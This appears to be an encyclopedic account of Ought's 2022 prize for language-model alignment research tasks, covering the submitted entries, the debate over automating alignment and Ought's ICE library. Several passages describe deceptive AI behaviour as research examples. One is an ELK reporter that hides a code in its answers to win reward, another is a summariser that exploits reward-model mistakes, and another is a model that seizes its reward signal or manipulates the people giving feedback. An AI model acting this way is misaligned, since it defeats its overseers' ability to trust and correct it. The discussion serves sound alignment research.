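# Ought's 2022 Prize for Alignment Research Tasks

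## Why Ought offered the prize and what it asked for, April 2022

Ought, a non-profit machine-learning lab, ran the Prize for Alignment Research Tasks in the spring of 2022. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Ought offered between $200 and $2,000 for each well-specified alignment research task that a language model might one day help with, and planned to publish the tasks as an open dataset. The lab wanted to make progress on the disagreement over whether AI could substantially help with alignment before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It also wanted to steer AI research towards giving that help.

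Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, and William Saunders posted the offer on 29 April 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment. Saunders, who writes there as William_S, was then on OpenAI's alignment team, in a group that trained language models to spot mistakes in other language models' output.

### Ought and its research assistant

In April 2022 Ought had eight people and one project, an AI research assistant called Elicit. Grants from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and others paid for it. Ought's *Most important takeaways* (2022), a page for users written four days before the prize, describes how Elicit worked. When a user typed a question, Elicit fetched the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 matches in the Semantic Scholar database. Two language models ranked them, and a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on roughly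 2,000 examples wrote a short takeaway from each of the eight highest-ranked abstracts. Ought told users to think of the results as about 80–90% accurate. About 1,500 people used the tool each month, according to Ought's *Elicit*, a progress report from the same month.

Ought had chosen this chain of small steps on principle. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. Outcome-based systems, at one end, are optimised end to end and judged by their final results. Process-based systems, at the other, follow a breakdown of the task that people can understand, with direct supervision of each reasoning step. Ought wanted process supervision and relied on factored cognition to get it, which means splitting a hard question into smaller ones that people or models can answer and check separately. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses the example of whether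 iron supplements would help a particular person. The steps are to pin down the question, search for candidate papers, check whether each study is relevant, is a randomised trial and has an acceptable risk of bias, discard the studies that fail, and combine the rest. A person can demonstrate each of these steps and grade a machine's attempt at it.

The case for working this way is strongest where outcomes arrive too late to learn from, and Ought listed alignment research among such tasks, along with multi-decade forecasting and AI policy. The lab also expected that a capable system trained on outcome measures would eventually game them. It acknowledged as evidence against its approach that end-to-end training had replaced more structured systems in both computer vision and language processing. It is also unclear whether people can predict the failures of a pipeline with thousands of steps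 better than those of a system trained towards one known goal. The idea has lasted nonetheless, and a later discussion of it, *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, records a newer name, MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

Elicit did little for alignment researchers, though. It worked best on empirical questions about the effect of one thing on another, and it searched academic papers, while much alignment writing appears on forums. One reader of the progress report had mostly stopped using Elicit for alignment after a few searches turned up nothing, and found it far more useful for general machine learning. Another reader worried that the tool might speed up AI capabilities more than safety. Ought replied that it would concentrate on safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, and conceded that it was "not doing this very well today". Asking those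 researchers to write down what they needed was an easy first step.

### The dispute over automating alignment

Ought's announcement opened with four quotations. The oldest is a question from Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor. In 2019, Dai compared five scenarios in which AI safety succeeds, ranging from a benevolent AI that takes over the world to a research assistant that helps its makers reach one of the other scenarios. The assistant compared well because it had low autonomy and low difficulty, required only a small lead over competitors, and didn't need strong global coordination. Dai then asked whether this justified aiming for the assistant as the stepping stone.

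Jan Leike, of OpenAI's alignment team, argued in *alignment mvp* (2022) that humans may be unable to solve alignment once and for all, but may not have to. They need a minimal viable product, or "MVP" in start-up terms, which here means a system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the work of aligning its successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel, and because judging an idea is often easier than having one. For example, a model could generate a million alignment ideas for people to pick from. The field at the time had more projects than people to pursue them, and automation would let it turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress. The main drawback, according to Leike, is that most of the time spent on empirical alignment research goes into ordinary machine-learning work, so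 a system that can do alignment research may already be automating machine-learning work.

The claim about judging drew the sharpest objection in the LessWrong discussion of Leike's post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. If developers select for proposals that look good to a reviewer, they also select for proposals that fool the reviewer. One commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2^200 possible texts would persuade a human reviewer and 2^100 of them are correct, a persuasive text picked at random has a one in 2^100 chance of being correct, and selecting further for persuasiveness doesn't improve that chance. But the same count applies to texts written by people, and human researchers plainly do better than that, so the count is weak evidence about how often persuasive proposals are correct. That depends on how hard it is to deceive a careful reviewer compared with doing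 good work, which varies by field. Mathematicians recognise a proof far more easily than they find one, but philosophers don't have that advantage. Leike doubted that unaided humans could reject every bad proposal and was counting on AI tools to help them find the flaws.

Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had recently posed one of the problems that the prize would use as an example, commented in the same discussion. The announcement quotes him as saying that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems is about as important as doing the research oneself. Ought used an ellipsis to cut his list of ways the plan could fail. AI might become catastrophically risky before it becomes good at alignment. Overseers might be unable to tell what counts as progress. Some work might have to be done in a long sequence, so that a late burst of effort couldn't make up for a slow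 start. Or alignment might have no solution, in which case it would be better to learn that early. Christiano gave these as reasons for humans to keep working on alignment in advance, and his full comment is much less optimistic than the excerpt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the plan altogether in an email to the AI researcher Rohin Shah on 6 November 2021, which appears in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Shah had drafted a summary in which Yudkowsky called it plausible but unlikely that narrow AI could do alignment research better than humans. Yudkowsky answered that it was not plausible at all. He argued that such a system is dangerous because its work is so powerful, however it does that work, and that asking for a safely weak system that does world-saving work is asking for "nonwet water". Shah pointed out that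 Yudkowsky had elsewhere ranked the idea among the more plausible "advance-specified miracles", though that term still implies that success is unlikely.

Yudkowsky made the argument more fully in a September 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. Ngo suggested that AI might make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require a system to write AI code and to model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanotechnology. He also argued that developers could not train the useful ability without the dangerous one, just as a system that is very good at driving red cars can drive blue cars even if nobody trained it on them. He allowed an exception for mathematics, where a system with shallow patterns, a huge memory and deep search might prove a hard theorem without becoming dangerous. *Ngo's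 view on alignment difficulty* includes a comment in which he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. Refuting his view would therefore take an AI that makes a decisive difference to alignment itself while staying safe, not just one that does impressive mathematics.

Ngo replied that evolution shaped humans to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science. A machine trained mostly to answer questions and understand the world could therefore become as good at science as Einstein well before it became comparably good at seizing power, and could help in the meantime. Christiano, in the comments on Leike's post, complained that Yudkowsky had never really explained his confidence in his view, and that related intuitions, such as the expected difficulty of getting AI to understand what people mean, had not fared well. Christiano himself gave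 roughly a 50–50 chance that AI would surpass humans at advancing AI before the alignment progress came.

It is less clear how far these people were disagreeing about the same thing. In his exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky asked for concrete examples of safe, narrow help with alignment, complaining that the phrase covers very different things: a genius machine that hands over a finished textbook on alignment, a tool for literature reviews, or clever training tricks for translating a network's internal numbers into human language. Shah offered specific tasks of the last kind. An assistant could give human-readable names to a network's neurons, rewrite the network as readable Python, or hunt for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky replied that these would not be enough, since better transparency might reveal a system planning to kill people but not give anyone the means to change it. He did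 not say that AI would be unable to do the tasks. Shah agreed that the distinctions were useful but said they had not turned out to be the crux.

Ought first asked whether the dispute was real or whether people simply meant different tasks by "alignment research". A list of concrete tasks can answer that question, but it is less suited to showing whether those tasks would suffice to make advanced AI safe, which is what Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about. The argument has since continued in much the same terms. A later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adopts Leike's "alignment MVP" as its goal.

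### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Ought wrote that everyone could agree AI can help alignment research a little, for example by making papers slightly faster to write. The open question was whether it could help enough to make a significant difference. According to the announcement, if AI can automate the easy 70% of alignment work but cannot help with the hard 30%, the hard part remains a bottleneck.

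If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people do, and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If *p* is 0.7 and the automated part takes no time, the speedup is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so a ten-year programme still takes three years. If the automated part still takes a tenth of its old time because people have to check the output, the speedup drops to 1/0.37, or 2.7. Even if checking took no time, a tenfold speedup would require automating 90% of the work, a hundredfold speedup 99%, and a thousandfold speedup 99.9%. Leike reasoned the same way a year later in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), saying that one would want 99% or 99.9% of the tasks automated.

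The 70% and 30% figures were illustrative, not measured. The formula assumes that the total amount of work is fixed and that researchers freed from easy tasks would be just as productive on hard ones. It also ignores any effect of one part on the other. Being able to run a hundred experiments with little effort may make the hard part easier, which is roughly what Leike was hoping for. The formula overestimates the gain if the hard 30% is beyond human ability and not just slow, because freeing up time for it would then achieve nothing. A threefold gain in alignment research also would not improve safety if AI capabilities research sped up threefold as well.

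### What counted as a task

To get past percentages, Ought asked for tasks in a fixed format. A task had to capture part of a researcher's workflow, and it had to pass a test: if a machine could produce outputs about as good as the sample ones, that would substantially help the researcher in the situation described. Each entry needed:

- a context, saying who the user is and what that person is trying to do;
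- an input type, such as a link to a paper;
- an output type, such as a summary of it;
- optionally, information constraints, which limit what the system may have read beforehand so that it cannot simply look up the answer;
- between 2 and 20 instances, each a worked example with an input and the output a good system would give.

The first example entry was a task of answering questions about a research paper, for a researcher who wants to grasp its key ideas faster or more reliably than by reading it. The input is the paper and the conversation so far, and the output is the assistant's next answer. The system may use web data only up to 27 April 2022. Both instances concern a paper on training a model to write summaries from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which summaries people prefer, and the summariser is then trained to produce summaries that the reward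 model scores highly. The researcher asks why the paper uses a "KL penalty", a cost that grows as the summariser drifts from its original behaviour. The sample answer is that the reward model learned from outputs of the original kind, and the penalty keeps the summariser from producing text unlike them.

The second instance continues the conversation with the question of why drifting matters. According to the sample answer, the reward model makes mistakes on unfamiliar text, and training pushes the summariser towards the mistakes that give high scores. If the few summaries containing a certain word all had high ratings, the reward model may score the word highly everywhere, and the summariser will learn to use it all the time. The answer then points the researcher to evidence in the paper that this happens, and a careful reader could check every part of the answer.

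Ought's other example entry was about Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. In the usual set-up, one part of the system, the predictor, forecasts events, and another, the reporter, answers questions about them, including events that no camera shows. The task was to propose new ways of getting an honest reporter, and to criticise them. Because an earlier prize had already produced ELK proposals, the constraints cut off web data at 8 March 2022 and excluded that prize's results by name.

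The sample proposal is based on the idea that honest answers should tell a listener something about the world. It would train an extra model to predict other facts from the reporter's answers, such as the predictor's internal activations, and reward the reporter when the extra model does well. The task in the next instance is to find how this could fail. In the example, someone asks the reporter whether the dark side of the moon is hotter than usual right now, which no human knows. A dishonest reporter could use its answer as a code for whether some neuron in the predictor is above or below zero. The extra model would learn the code and predict very well, so the reporter would be rewarded despite saying nothing true about the moon.

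This task is research on a small scale, so Ought would consider the system useful if some of its ideas were worth pursuing and some of its criticisms broadly correct, even if others were wrong or incoherent. That standard makes sense only if the researcher can quickly spot the good ones, which is Leike's claim about judging and generating applied to a single conversation. Below the two examples, Ought listed 21 rougher suggestions, including naming a concept, carrying out the first step of a research plan, and writing a LessWrong comment that gets many upvotes.

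### What earned more money, and the rules

Payment ranged from $200 to $2,000, depending on the number of instances and on five desirable qualities. These included being different from the tasks Ought already had and being easy to extend with many more examples if a training set were needed. Ought also wanted help with the hardest parts of alignment research, so generating good new ELK ideas would count for more than summarising papers. It preferred sample outputs that included the reasoning as well as the answer, in keeping with its focus on process supervision.

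Finally, Ought wanted tasks that would help alignment research more than AI capabilities in general. Ought noted in the announcement that turning a rough proposal into code for an experiment helps both, whereas checking philosophical reasoning about human values might help alignment more. This criterion partly addresses the drawback Leike had admitted. However, the tasks that help capabilities least tend to be the philosophical ones, where good outputs are hardest to recognise and contest entries are therefore hardest to judge.

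Entrants submitted tasks as comments under the announcement, and could post one or two instances first and wait for feedback before writing the rest. If a task built on someone else's, both entrants would share the prize. If Ought wrote a paper on the dataset, everyone with a task in it could be a coauthor. The organisers would judge entries against the qualities they had listed and consider arguments in the replies. They expected most winning entries to include more than two examples and to be ones that most alignment researchers would endorse if asked. If too many entries arrived, Ought might bring in outside help or filter by upvotes.

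The organisers aimed to consider every submission that arrived before 31 May 2022, and said they would probably pay some prizes before then. Afterwards they would put the tasks into a standard format and release them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the material, or under the most permissive licence the submissions allowed. Ought would also use the tasks to plan its work on Elicit, and thought it would probably eventually collect much more data for the best tasks to train and test models.

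### The limits the organisers admitted

Ought acknowledged that the design had a weakness, because tasks written separately from the tools were likely to suit language models poorly. Ideally, the same people would develop both together, adjusting each task until a model could make some progress on it. The organisers expected models to work as parts of a larger process, for instance by suggesting how to split a task into subtasks, rather than to produce the finished output directly from the task's input. These subtasks might look quite unlike the original task.

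For this reason they called failure on the tasks "only a small negative update" on whether AI could support alignment research. Suppose, for illustration, that an off-the-shelf model of 2022 would fail nine such tasks in ten if automation were feasible with better tools, and all ten if it were not. One failure would then multiply the odds against feasibility by only 10/9. One success would rule out the possibility that automation was infeasible, so the organisers could fairly count any success as good news.

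Success on the tasks would show that models were useful, but it would only sometimes bear on the dispute. Yudkowsky already granted that AI could safely help with literature reviews, so a model that summarised papers well would have helped Ought decide what to build next without giving him a reason to change his mind. Only success on tasks like the ELK example could bear on his view, and the number of such tasks in the dataset depended on what people submitted.

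## What people submitted in May 2022

People posted 24 proposals as comments under Ought's announcement. Twenty-one included at least the required two worked examples, and 11 of those included three to five.

At most 19 people wrote the 24 entries, because some wrote more than one. Nicholas Schiefer wrote three and Francis Rhys Ward wrote one, according to *All of Nicholas Schiefer's Comments + Replies* and *All of Francis Rhys Ward's Comments + Replies*. Another person wrote the entries on advice, feedback and "steelmanning" (putting an idea in its strongest form), and said that a real product should merge the three. Someone else wrote the entries on training objectives and recognising machine-written text.

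| Purpose | Proposed tasks, with the number of worked examples |
|---|---|
| Finding and reading literature | Identifying the background a concept requires (5); rating a paper's relevance to a problem (4); picking out ideas that are new to the reader (2); checking a reader's understanding of a paper (2) |
| Criticising ideas | Giving feedback on alignment proposals (4); steelmanning them (4); giving obvious advice about plans (3); spotting hidden errors in past writing (2); predicting why Yudkowsky would reject an approach (0); finding what would really maximise a stated objective (0) |
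| Proposing research or experiments | Suggesting experiments that challenge an assumption (3); applying an abstract proposal to a concrete system (2); expanding a vague idea (2); ranking research questions (2) |
| Writing and explaining | Putting mathematics into plain language (3); drawing a diagram of a model (3); summarising a proposal as an account of how training would produce a safe system (2); merging synonyms in a draft (2); turning speech into forum posts (0) |
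| Organising people | Answering questions about who works on what (4); dividing a project among experts (2) |
| Examining and testing models | Finding inputs that make a model misbehave (3); telling machine-written text from human writing (3); extracting a training objective from a model's parameters (2) |

### What does a reader need to know first?

The entry on background knowledge shows how hard it can be to write down a research task. Its author, identified only as "Alex", meant it for people teaching themselves alignment and researchers who meet an unfamiliar concept in a paper. The system would take a paper or a concept and return its immediate prerequisites, ideally with summaries of sources that explain them. If a prerequisite was also unfamiliar, the user could run the system again on that concept.

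Alex split this into finding the high-level concepts in a paper, listing what each concept requires, and explaining those requirements. Elicit was already doing something like the last step, or trying to, so Alex wrote examples for the first two.

The first problem was the term "high-level", which Alex had defined as requiring a lot of background. For a forum post about the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit, Alex listed counterfactual impact, the Shapley value, funging (one donor's money displacing another's), leverage and computability. The Shapley value matters most for understanding the post, but a system that followed the definition strictly might choose computability, which appears only in a footnote. Alex ended up roughly content with a list of the paper's complicated vocabulary.

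Listing prerequisites was harder still. For the Shapley value, Alex listed expected value and marginal contribution, and beneath them weighted averages, elementary probability, utility, payoffs, agents, fixed costs and variable costs. Suppose Ann would earn 10 alone, Ben would earn 20 alone, and together they would earn 50. If Ann starts, she adds 10 and Ben adds 40 by joining. If Ben starts, he adds 20 and Ann adds 30. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, which gives Ann 20 and Ben 30. A reader can follow this calculation without knowing about fixed costs, but needs the idea of people joining in different orders, which Alex's list leaves out.

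Computability concerns which problems a computer could solve given unlimited time and memory. Alex listed computational problems, computable functions, Turing machines (a simple abstract model of a computer) and computational complexity. The last arguably builds on computability rather than the reverse, because complexity theory studies how much time or memory a solvable problem takes. Alex began to expand the list, saw how deep it would go, and deleted everything below the first level.

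Alex found it much easier to choose prerequisites while looking at the original post, and suggested that the input should be a concept as a particular paper uses it. Small, narrow concepts are easy to explain and quick for a reader to check off, but breaking them down would never reveal some large prerequisites. Alex had no solution to this, was unhappy with the examples, and called the task "much harder, but much more interesting" than expected. This is a problem under Ought's test of a good task, because a system that only matches examples their author doubts may not help much.

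One commenter wondered whether it would be enough to have a wiki, a site like Metacademy (which maps concepts and their prerequisites), or authors list the background. People could map a small network of concepts by hand. Alex expected the network to be very large, especially if users kept exploring further, but accepted that a good wiki might replace much of the tool once somebody had filled it. Automation might then be most useful for filling the wiki.

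### Rating a paper's relevance

A commenter called P. wanted help with literature searches where the researcher doesn't know what to search for. The input is a problem and a link to a document, optionally with notes on what the researcher has already tried. The output is an explanation of why the document might be useful and a score. Ideally, the score is the document's percentile among the pages the researcher has time to look at.

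The four examples P. submitted to Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* all concern translating a description between two ways of dividing the world into things and properties. This is close to ELK, where a model's internal picture of the world may not match a person's. A paper on what happens to an AI's goals when its picture of the world changes scored 80%. A paper on turning photographs of horses into zebras scored 63%, and one on machine translation without paired sentences scored 45%. A linguistics paper with "ontological" and "translation" in its title scored below 1%. A keyword search would probably rank the linguistics paper above the one on horses and zebras, and P. reported that searching Google Scholar for "ontological translation" gave terrible results.

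The explanations are useful by themselves. For example, P. warned that the method in the zebra paper is prone to hiding information in its outputs, the same trick as the dishonest reporter's code in Ought's ELK example. P. admitted to making up the percentiles, and nobody can say whether 63% is right until someone solves the problem and looks back at what helped. P. wanted to collect real ratings from researchers as they used the system. Those ratings would measure whether a paper seemed useful to them, so a paper that seemed useless but turned out to be essential to the solution would still get a low score.

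### Critics, and the cost of checking them

*Task: Spotting hidden errors and implications in past writings on alignment* is the most ambitious of the six critique tasks. Current alignment work depends on many older arguments, and a mistake in one of them could change the whole problem. The system would read a text and return a possible mistake or overlooked implication, and where it appears.

One example starts from a warning about inner alignment failure, in which a trained system ends up with goals other than the one its training rewarded. The precedent is humans, who use contraception although evolution selected them for passing on their genes. The sample answer is that if human values came from such a failure, preventing it in AI means preventing the process that produced human values. In the other example, Yudkowsky marvels that Einstein did physics with a brain adapted to hunting deer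 and arguing over the meat. The sample answer is that this description of the brain is wrong, because a brain so specialised should not generalise far beyond the ancestral environment, and human brains plainly do.

Neither answer clearly identifies a mistake, though both are worth thinking about. People who want an AI to pursue a particular goal can agree that evolution failed to instil its own goal, and want to avoid the same failure for that reason. Yudkowsky could reply that humans do generalise to physics, but much less well than a mind built for it would. Settling either point takes a discussion between people who know the subject.

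The entry's author expected the task to be very difficult, perhaps too difficult for Chinchilla, a large DeepMind language model from that spring. But the author thought one real success could "entirely change the game", so it would be worth going through thousands of false positives to find it.

Suppose a system raises 5,000 false alarms for each real discovery. At half an hour per alarm, checking them takes 2,500 hours, or about 15 months of one person's work, which is a small amount for a discovery that redirects a field. At a full day per alarm, it takes 20 years. Errors by the checkers could be a bigger problem than their time. If they correctly dismiss 99% of the false alarms, 50 remain, and the real discovery is one of 51 objections that a careful reader has accepted. A second reader helps only if the two tend to make different mistakes. The author's argument therefore works best when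 most false alarms are obvious nonsense, and it gets weaker as models get better at writing plausible ones. It also requires the discovery to concern an assumption that a lot of other work depends on.

Ward's entry on red-teaming mostly avoids this problem. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a model behave badly. The system would propose inputs to try, based on the target model's parameters, a description of its training or samples of its behaviour. Thousands of failed attempts would do little harm, because the researcher can test each proposed input on the target model.

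*Task: Feedback on alignment proposals* had the more modest aim of saving people from dead ends by telling them the common criticisms of their ideas. The input is a proposal or a general research direction. In one of its four examples, the proposal is to isolate an AI from the outside world. The answer, taken from the online reference site Arbital, is that the AI needs a channel through which it can tell people something important but cannot manipulate them, and nobody knows how to build one that would matter enough. In another, the proposal is to train AI on human feedback, and the answer is that a sufficiently intelligent model could seize control of the reward signal or manipulate the people giving the feedback. In a third, the proposal is an alignment research assistant much like Elicit, and the criticisms are that it would speed up capabilities research too and that companies already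 have reasons to build one.

These are standard objections, which makes the task easier for a language model and probably more useful to newcomers than to experts. Grading the answers is still difficult. In the remaining example, a researcher studies how biases in large datasets affect language models, and the sample feedback is that this work does not reduce existential risk. The same author's steelmanning entry uses the same input word for word, but its sample answer is that tools for locating bias inside a model might also locate deception or goals. A grader would have to accept both answers or settle a question that alignment researchers disagree about.

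### Reading a goal out of a network

The task in the entry on training objectives is to describe what a neural network was trained to do, given its complete design and parameters. For a network trained on the MNIST dataset, the answer would be "classifying handwritten digits". For the InceptionV1 network, it would be "labeling natural images". The author also wanted to test the system on unfamiliar designs and tasks, and to hide some of a network's layers to find out how much of the network the system needed.

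This task is much closer than the reading tasks to the central worry about advanced AI, which is that a system may behave well while pursuing something its makers did not intend. The author thought that failure to recover the objective would be an alarming sign of such a system, and rightly added that success would not rule one out. But failure might equally mean that the system reading the parameters was not good enough.

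The two examples also allow a shortcut. MNIST images have 28 by 28 pixels, so a network with 784 inputs and ten outputs is very likely a digit classifier, whatever its parameters are. A better test would use networks of identical shape trained for different purposes. Thousands of these would be easy to produce, and Ought wanted tasks that could grow into a training set.

The size of the input is a serious obstacle. A digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 100 units has 79,510 parameters, far more numbers than a language model of 2022 could read at once. The author asked whether Ought wanted only tasks suited to language models. Someone who was apparently an organiser, judging by the wording, replied that tasks beyond current models were fine, but that fully specified and smaller inputs would be better. The author then suggested summarising the network first, on the theory that most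 interactions between neurons don't matter for its overall behaviour, but conceded that no algorithm could do this fast enough.

### What the replies asked for

Several other replies seem to come from the organisers, and most of them asked for better examples. The forum user plex had proposed a system that reads a description of an approach and predicts why Yudkowsky would call it doomed, and had invited others to find real examples and collect the prize money. The reply asked for examples with information constraints, because predicting Yudkowsky's objections is more useful than looking them up. Another entry proposed a critic that takes an objective and describes what would really maximise it. Its examples were in shorthand, such as an AI told to maximise smiles that makes tiny molecular smiley faces. The reply asked for full examples, with each objective described the way someone who believed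 in it would describe it.

*Task: Identify How to Divide Up a Research Task Among Different Experts* gives the system a problem and a list of team members to divide the work among. Its examples concern the welfare of egg-laying hens and the spread of germs on surfaces. The entry on ranking research questions uses existential risks and the causes of obesity. Both entries got the reply that the task was potentially interesting but that examples from alignment would be better. The proposal to recognise machine-written text was judged too specific and less useful to alignment than the same author's entry on training objectives. One of its samples also seems mislabelled, since a passage that looks like a person's commentary on GPT-3's jokes is given zero probability of being human-written.

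Other readers were more encouraging. Alex Lawsen, possibly the Alex in the background entry, liked Schiefer's idea of putting mathematics into plain language because it would help people who use screen readers. Another commenter had already taught Elicit to give obvious advice, using ten examples about everyday problems such as putting off an email. The obvious-advice proposal was the only one that somebody had already more or less carried out, though not for alignment.

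### How the entries fared against the criteria

The main strength of the submissions was their variety. They covered most stages of a research project, from choosing a question to drawing the figures, and several would be easy to extend. The entry on checking a reader's understanding could draw on years of forum comments in which people summarise a paper and others correct them. The entry on forum posts would have a researcher talk an idea through while models transcribed it, divided it into paragraphs, and added headings and an abstract. Training data could come from existing posts with their headings and abstracts removed. The entry's chain of small steps was very close to how Ought expected people to use language models, but it fitted the contest's format badly because it had no single input and output and no worked examples.

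The entries did less well on information constraints. Only P. set a constraint that would stop a system from finding the answer in later work. Other authors took sample answers from public posts, papers and comments, and several wrote "none" under constraints, so a system could score well by having read the source. Some answers also go out of date. The entry on who works on what recommends the FTX Future Fund as a possible funder, but FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

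Ought had hoped that authors would write out the reasoning behind their answers, but few did. Drawing diagrams, merging synonyms and dividing up projects would help capabilities researchers about as much as alignment researchers. Alex argued that finding background knowledge would in practice help alignment researchers more, because ordinary textbooks and courses serve them less well.

Unlike Ought's ELK example, no entry asked for new solutions to an open alignment problem. Schiefer's entry on experiments that challenge assumptions perhaps came closest. One of its examples starts from the claim that a model trained on partly random data will treat the randomness as noise rather than learn an elaborate rule to fit it. The sample answer proposes training the model further on clean data. If the model adapts slowly, it may have learned the elaborate rule. According to the entry, nobody had run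 this experiment, so a system could not have looked up the result, but a researcher could have run it to find out.

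## What is known of the awards, the dataset and the effect on Elicit

On 30 May 2022, a reminder that the contest would close the next day appeared under Ought's announcement. Stuhlmüller thanked the entrants and promised that the two organisers would review the submissions over the following week, write a summary post and message the winners.

No summary post, list of winners or statement from a winner appears to be public. Neither does the openly licensed dataset or any paper about it, though a dataset could easily go unnoticed in a code repository. Saunders's LessWrong profile, William_S, shows that his next post there came in January 2023 and was about language models that refuse harmful requests. Ought's next posts there were about factored cognition. The organisers may still have paid winners, since they had planned to contact them privately and someone who received a few hundred dollars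 had little reason to announce it.

The rules imply that the prizes cost Ought at most $48,000. At the announced range of $200 to $2,000, accepting all 24 entries as separate tasks would have cost between $4,800 and $48,000. Ought could reject entries, so the real total may be well below $4,800.

### What other prizes published

Two other alignment prizes are much better documented. The AI Alignment Prize ran from 2017 to 2019 and rewarded new written work on alignment. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported the results of its first round in *From Announcement*, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported those of its fourth in *Announcement*. The Alignment Research Center published overall totals for the ELK prize, which rewarded proposals for getting an honest reporter.

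| Prize | Entries | Awards | Total paid or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round (2017) | Over 40 | 6 winners | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, fourth round (2018) | 10 | 4 prizes | $20,000 |
| ELK prize (2022) | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
| Ought's prize (2022) | 24 | Unknown | Unknown |

An outsider can work out from results like these how selective the judges were. About one in six ELK proposals won a main prize. The smallest main prize was $5,000, more than twice the most Ought offered for a task. The AI Alignment Prize named the winners of its fourth round, so anyone can read the entries the judges liked. Alexander Turner won a first prize for a way of penalising an AI's side effects, and a second prize went to Wei Dai, whose question about research assistants later opened Ought's announcement. The prize's published counts also show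 that entries fell from over 40 to 10 in about a year. One participant suspected that the polish of the winning entries had discouraged beginners.

Losing entries can be useful too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* describes a plan to release summaries of the proposals with counterexamples, so that people could see why an idea failed.

Ought's organisers meant to pay more for better tasks, so a list of awards would show how they judged the entries. It would show whether they paid ten times as much for a task about reading a training objective out of a network as for one about merging synonyms in a draft. It would also show whether they paid for entries they had criticised in the replies, such as the one about egg-laying hens. Anyone planning a similar contest would want to know both, but couldn't learn either from the replies alone.

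### Did the entries change Ought's plans?

Ought had written that the tasks would influence its plan for Elicit. Ten weeks after the deadline, its staff held an AMA ("ask me anything") on the Effective Altruism Forum and listed features they wanted to add, including brainstorming research directions, finding critiques and identifying possible collaborators. Contest entrants had proposed tasks closely related to all three.

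That similarity is weak evidence that the contest influenced Elicit, because Ought's own list of suggestions, published before anyone entered, already included generating ideas for solving a problem and ways a plan could fail. Elicit had a "possible critiques" feature by August, but it looked for papers that reached different conclusions, which is much more useful for critiquing an empirical claim than an alignment proposal. Staff did not mention the contest when they described these plans.

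Ought had faced the problem behind the contest in its early factored cognition experiments, when it struggled to decide whether people should break down reasoning about essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the method was bad or they had picked an unsuitable task. One of them later suspected that specifying tasks was "a pretty underrated obstacle for many alignment researchers". Alex's struggle to list the prerequisites of a concept would have illustrated this well, but Ought drew the lesson from its own experiments and from having a product, which made it clear which tasks mattered.

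On 16 September 2022 Ought held a "lab meeting" on factored cognition for other researchers. In the invitation, Ought promised progress on judging the quality of evidence in randomised controlled trials, and research directions that others could take up, such as models that criticise or verify answers. It also invited people without a machine-learning background to help create datasets. A collection of alignment tasks would have fitted that part of the programme well, but Ought did not mention one in the invitation.

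### The Interactive Composition Explorer

At the meeting, Ought previewed the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source Python library for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model. A resource list in Ought's *Factored Cognition* dates the library and its tutorial to September 2022, and Ought (2022) announced both on 6 October as part of its work on Elicit. ICE records the inputs and outputs of every call, so a developer can look for the step that went wrong.

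The tutorial, by Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, works through the question "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" Asked directly, the model replied that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. The program instead proceeds in this order:

1. One call asks the model for two to five smaller questions that would help. It produced five, including what creatine is, how it affects cognition and what its side effects on cognition are.
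2. Five calls answer these questions separately, at the same time.
3. A final call receives the five questions and answers as background and answers the original question.

This time the model answered that the evidence was mixed. Some studies had found better memory and reaction time, and others no significant effect.

The program can also split each smaller question again. If every question produces five more, the number of calls needed at depth *d* is

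*N*(*d*) = 2 + 5*N*(*d* − 1), with *N*(0) = 1.

The 2 stands for the call that writes the smaller questions and the call that combines their answers. One layer takes 7 calls, two take 37 and three take 187. The model's two-layer answer was that the effect is inconclusive, which adds little to its one-layer answer.

The second answer is more cautious than the first, but the example is only a demonstration. None of the calls looked anything up, so every answer came from the model's training. One of the five smaller questions, "How does creatine affect cognition?", restates the original question, and its answer already contained nearly everything in the final one. Asking the original question twice and comparing the answers might have worked as well as breaking it into smaller ones.

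Stuhlmüller and colleagues also showed how badly a model of that time could judge an answer. They gave it a school problem in which 16 people share eight dozen cookies equally, and asked whether 6 each was correct. The answer is correct, but the model put the probability at about 7%, which rose to 32% when they included the full working. Where a model does the judging, Leike's hope that judging research would be easier than producing it depended on models much better than this one.

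In January 2023, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues reported a more careful test in *Iterated Decomposition*, using ICE to improve three programs for answering questions about papers. Each time, they started with a simple program, ran it on papers for which they already had correct answers, and used ICE to find the failing step. They then changed that step and ran the program again. For example, if a program misdescribed the placebo in a trial, they could see whether it had picked the wrong section of the paper or misread the right one. One possible fix was to list the experiments in the paper first and ask about each separately.

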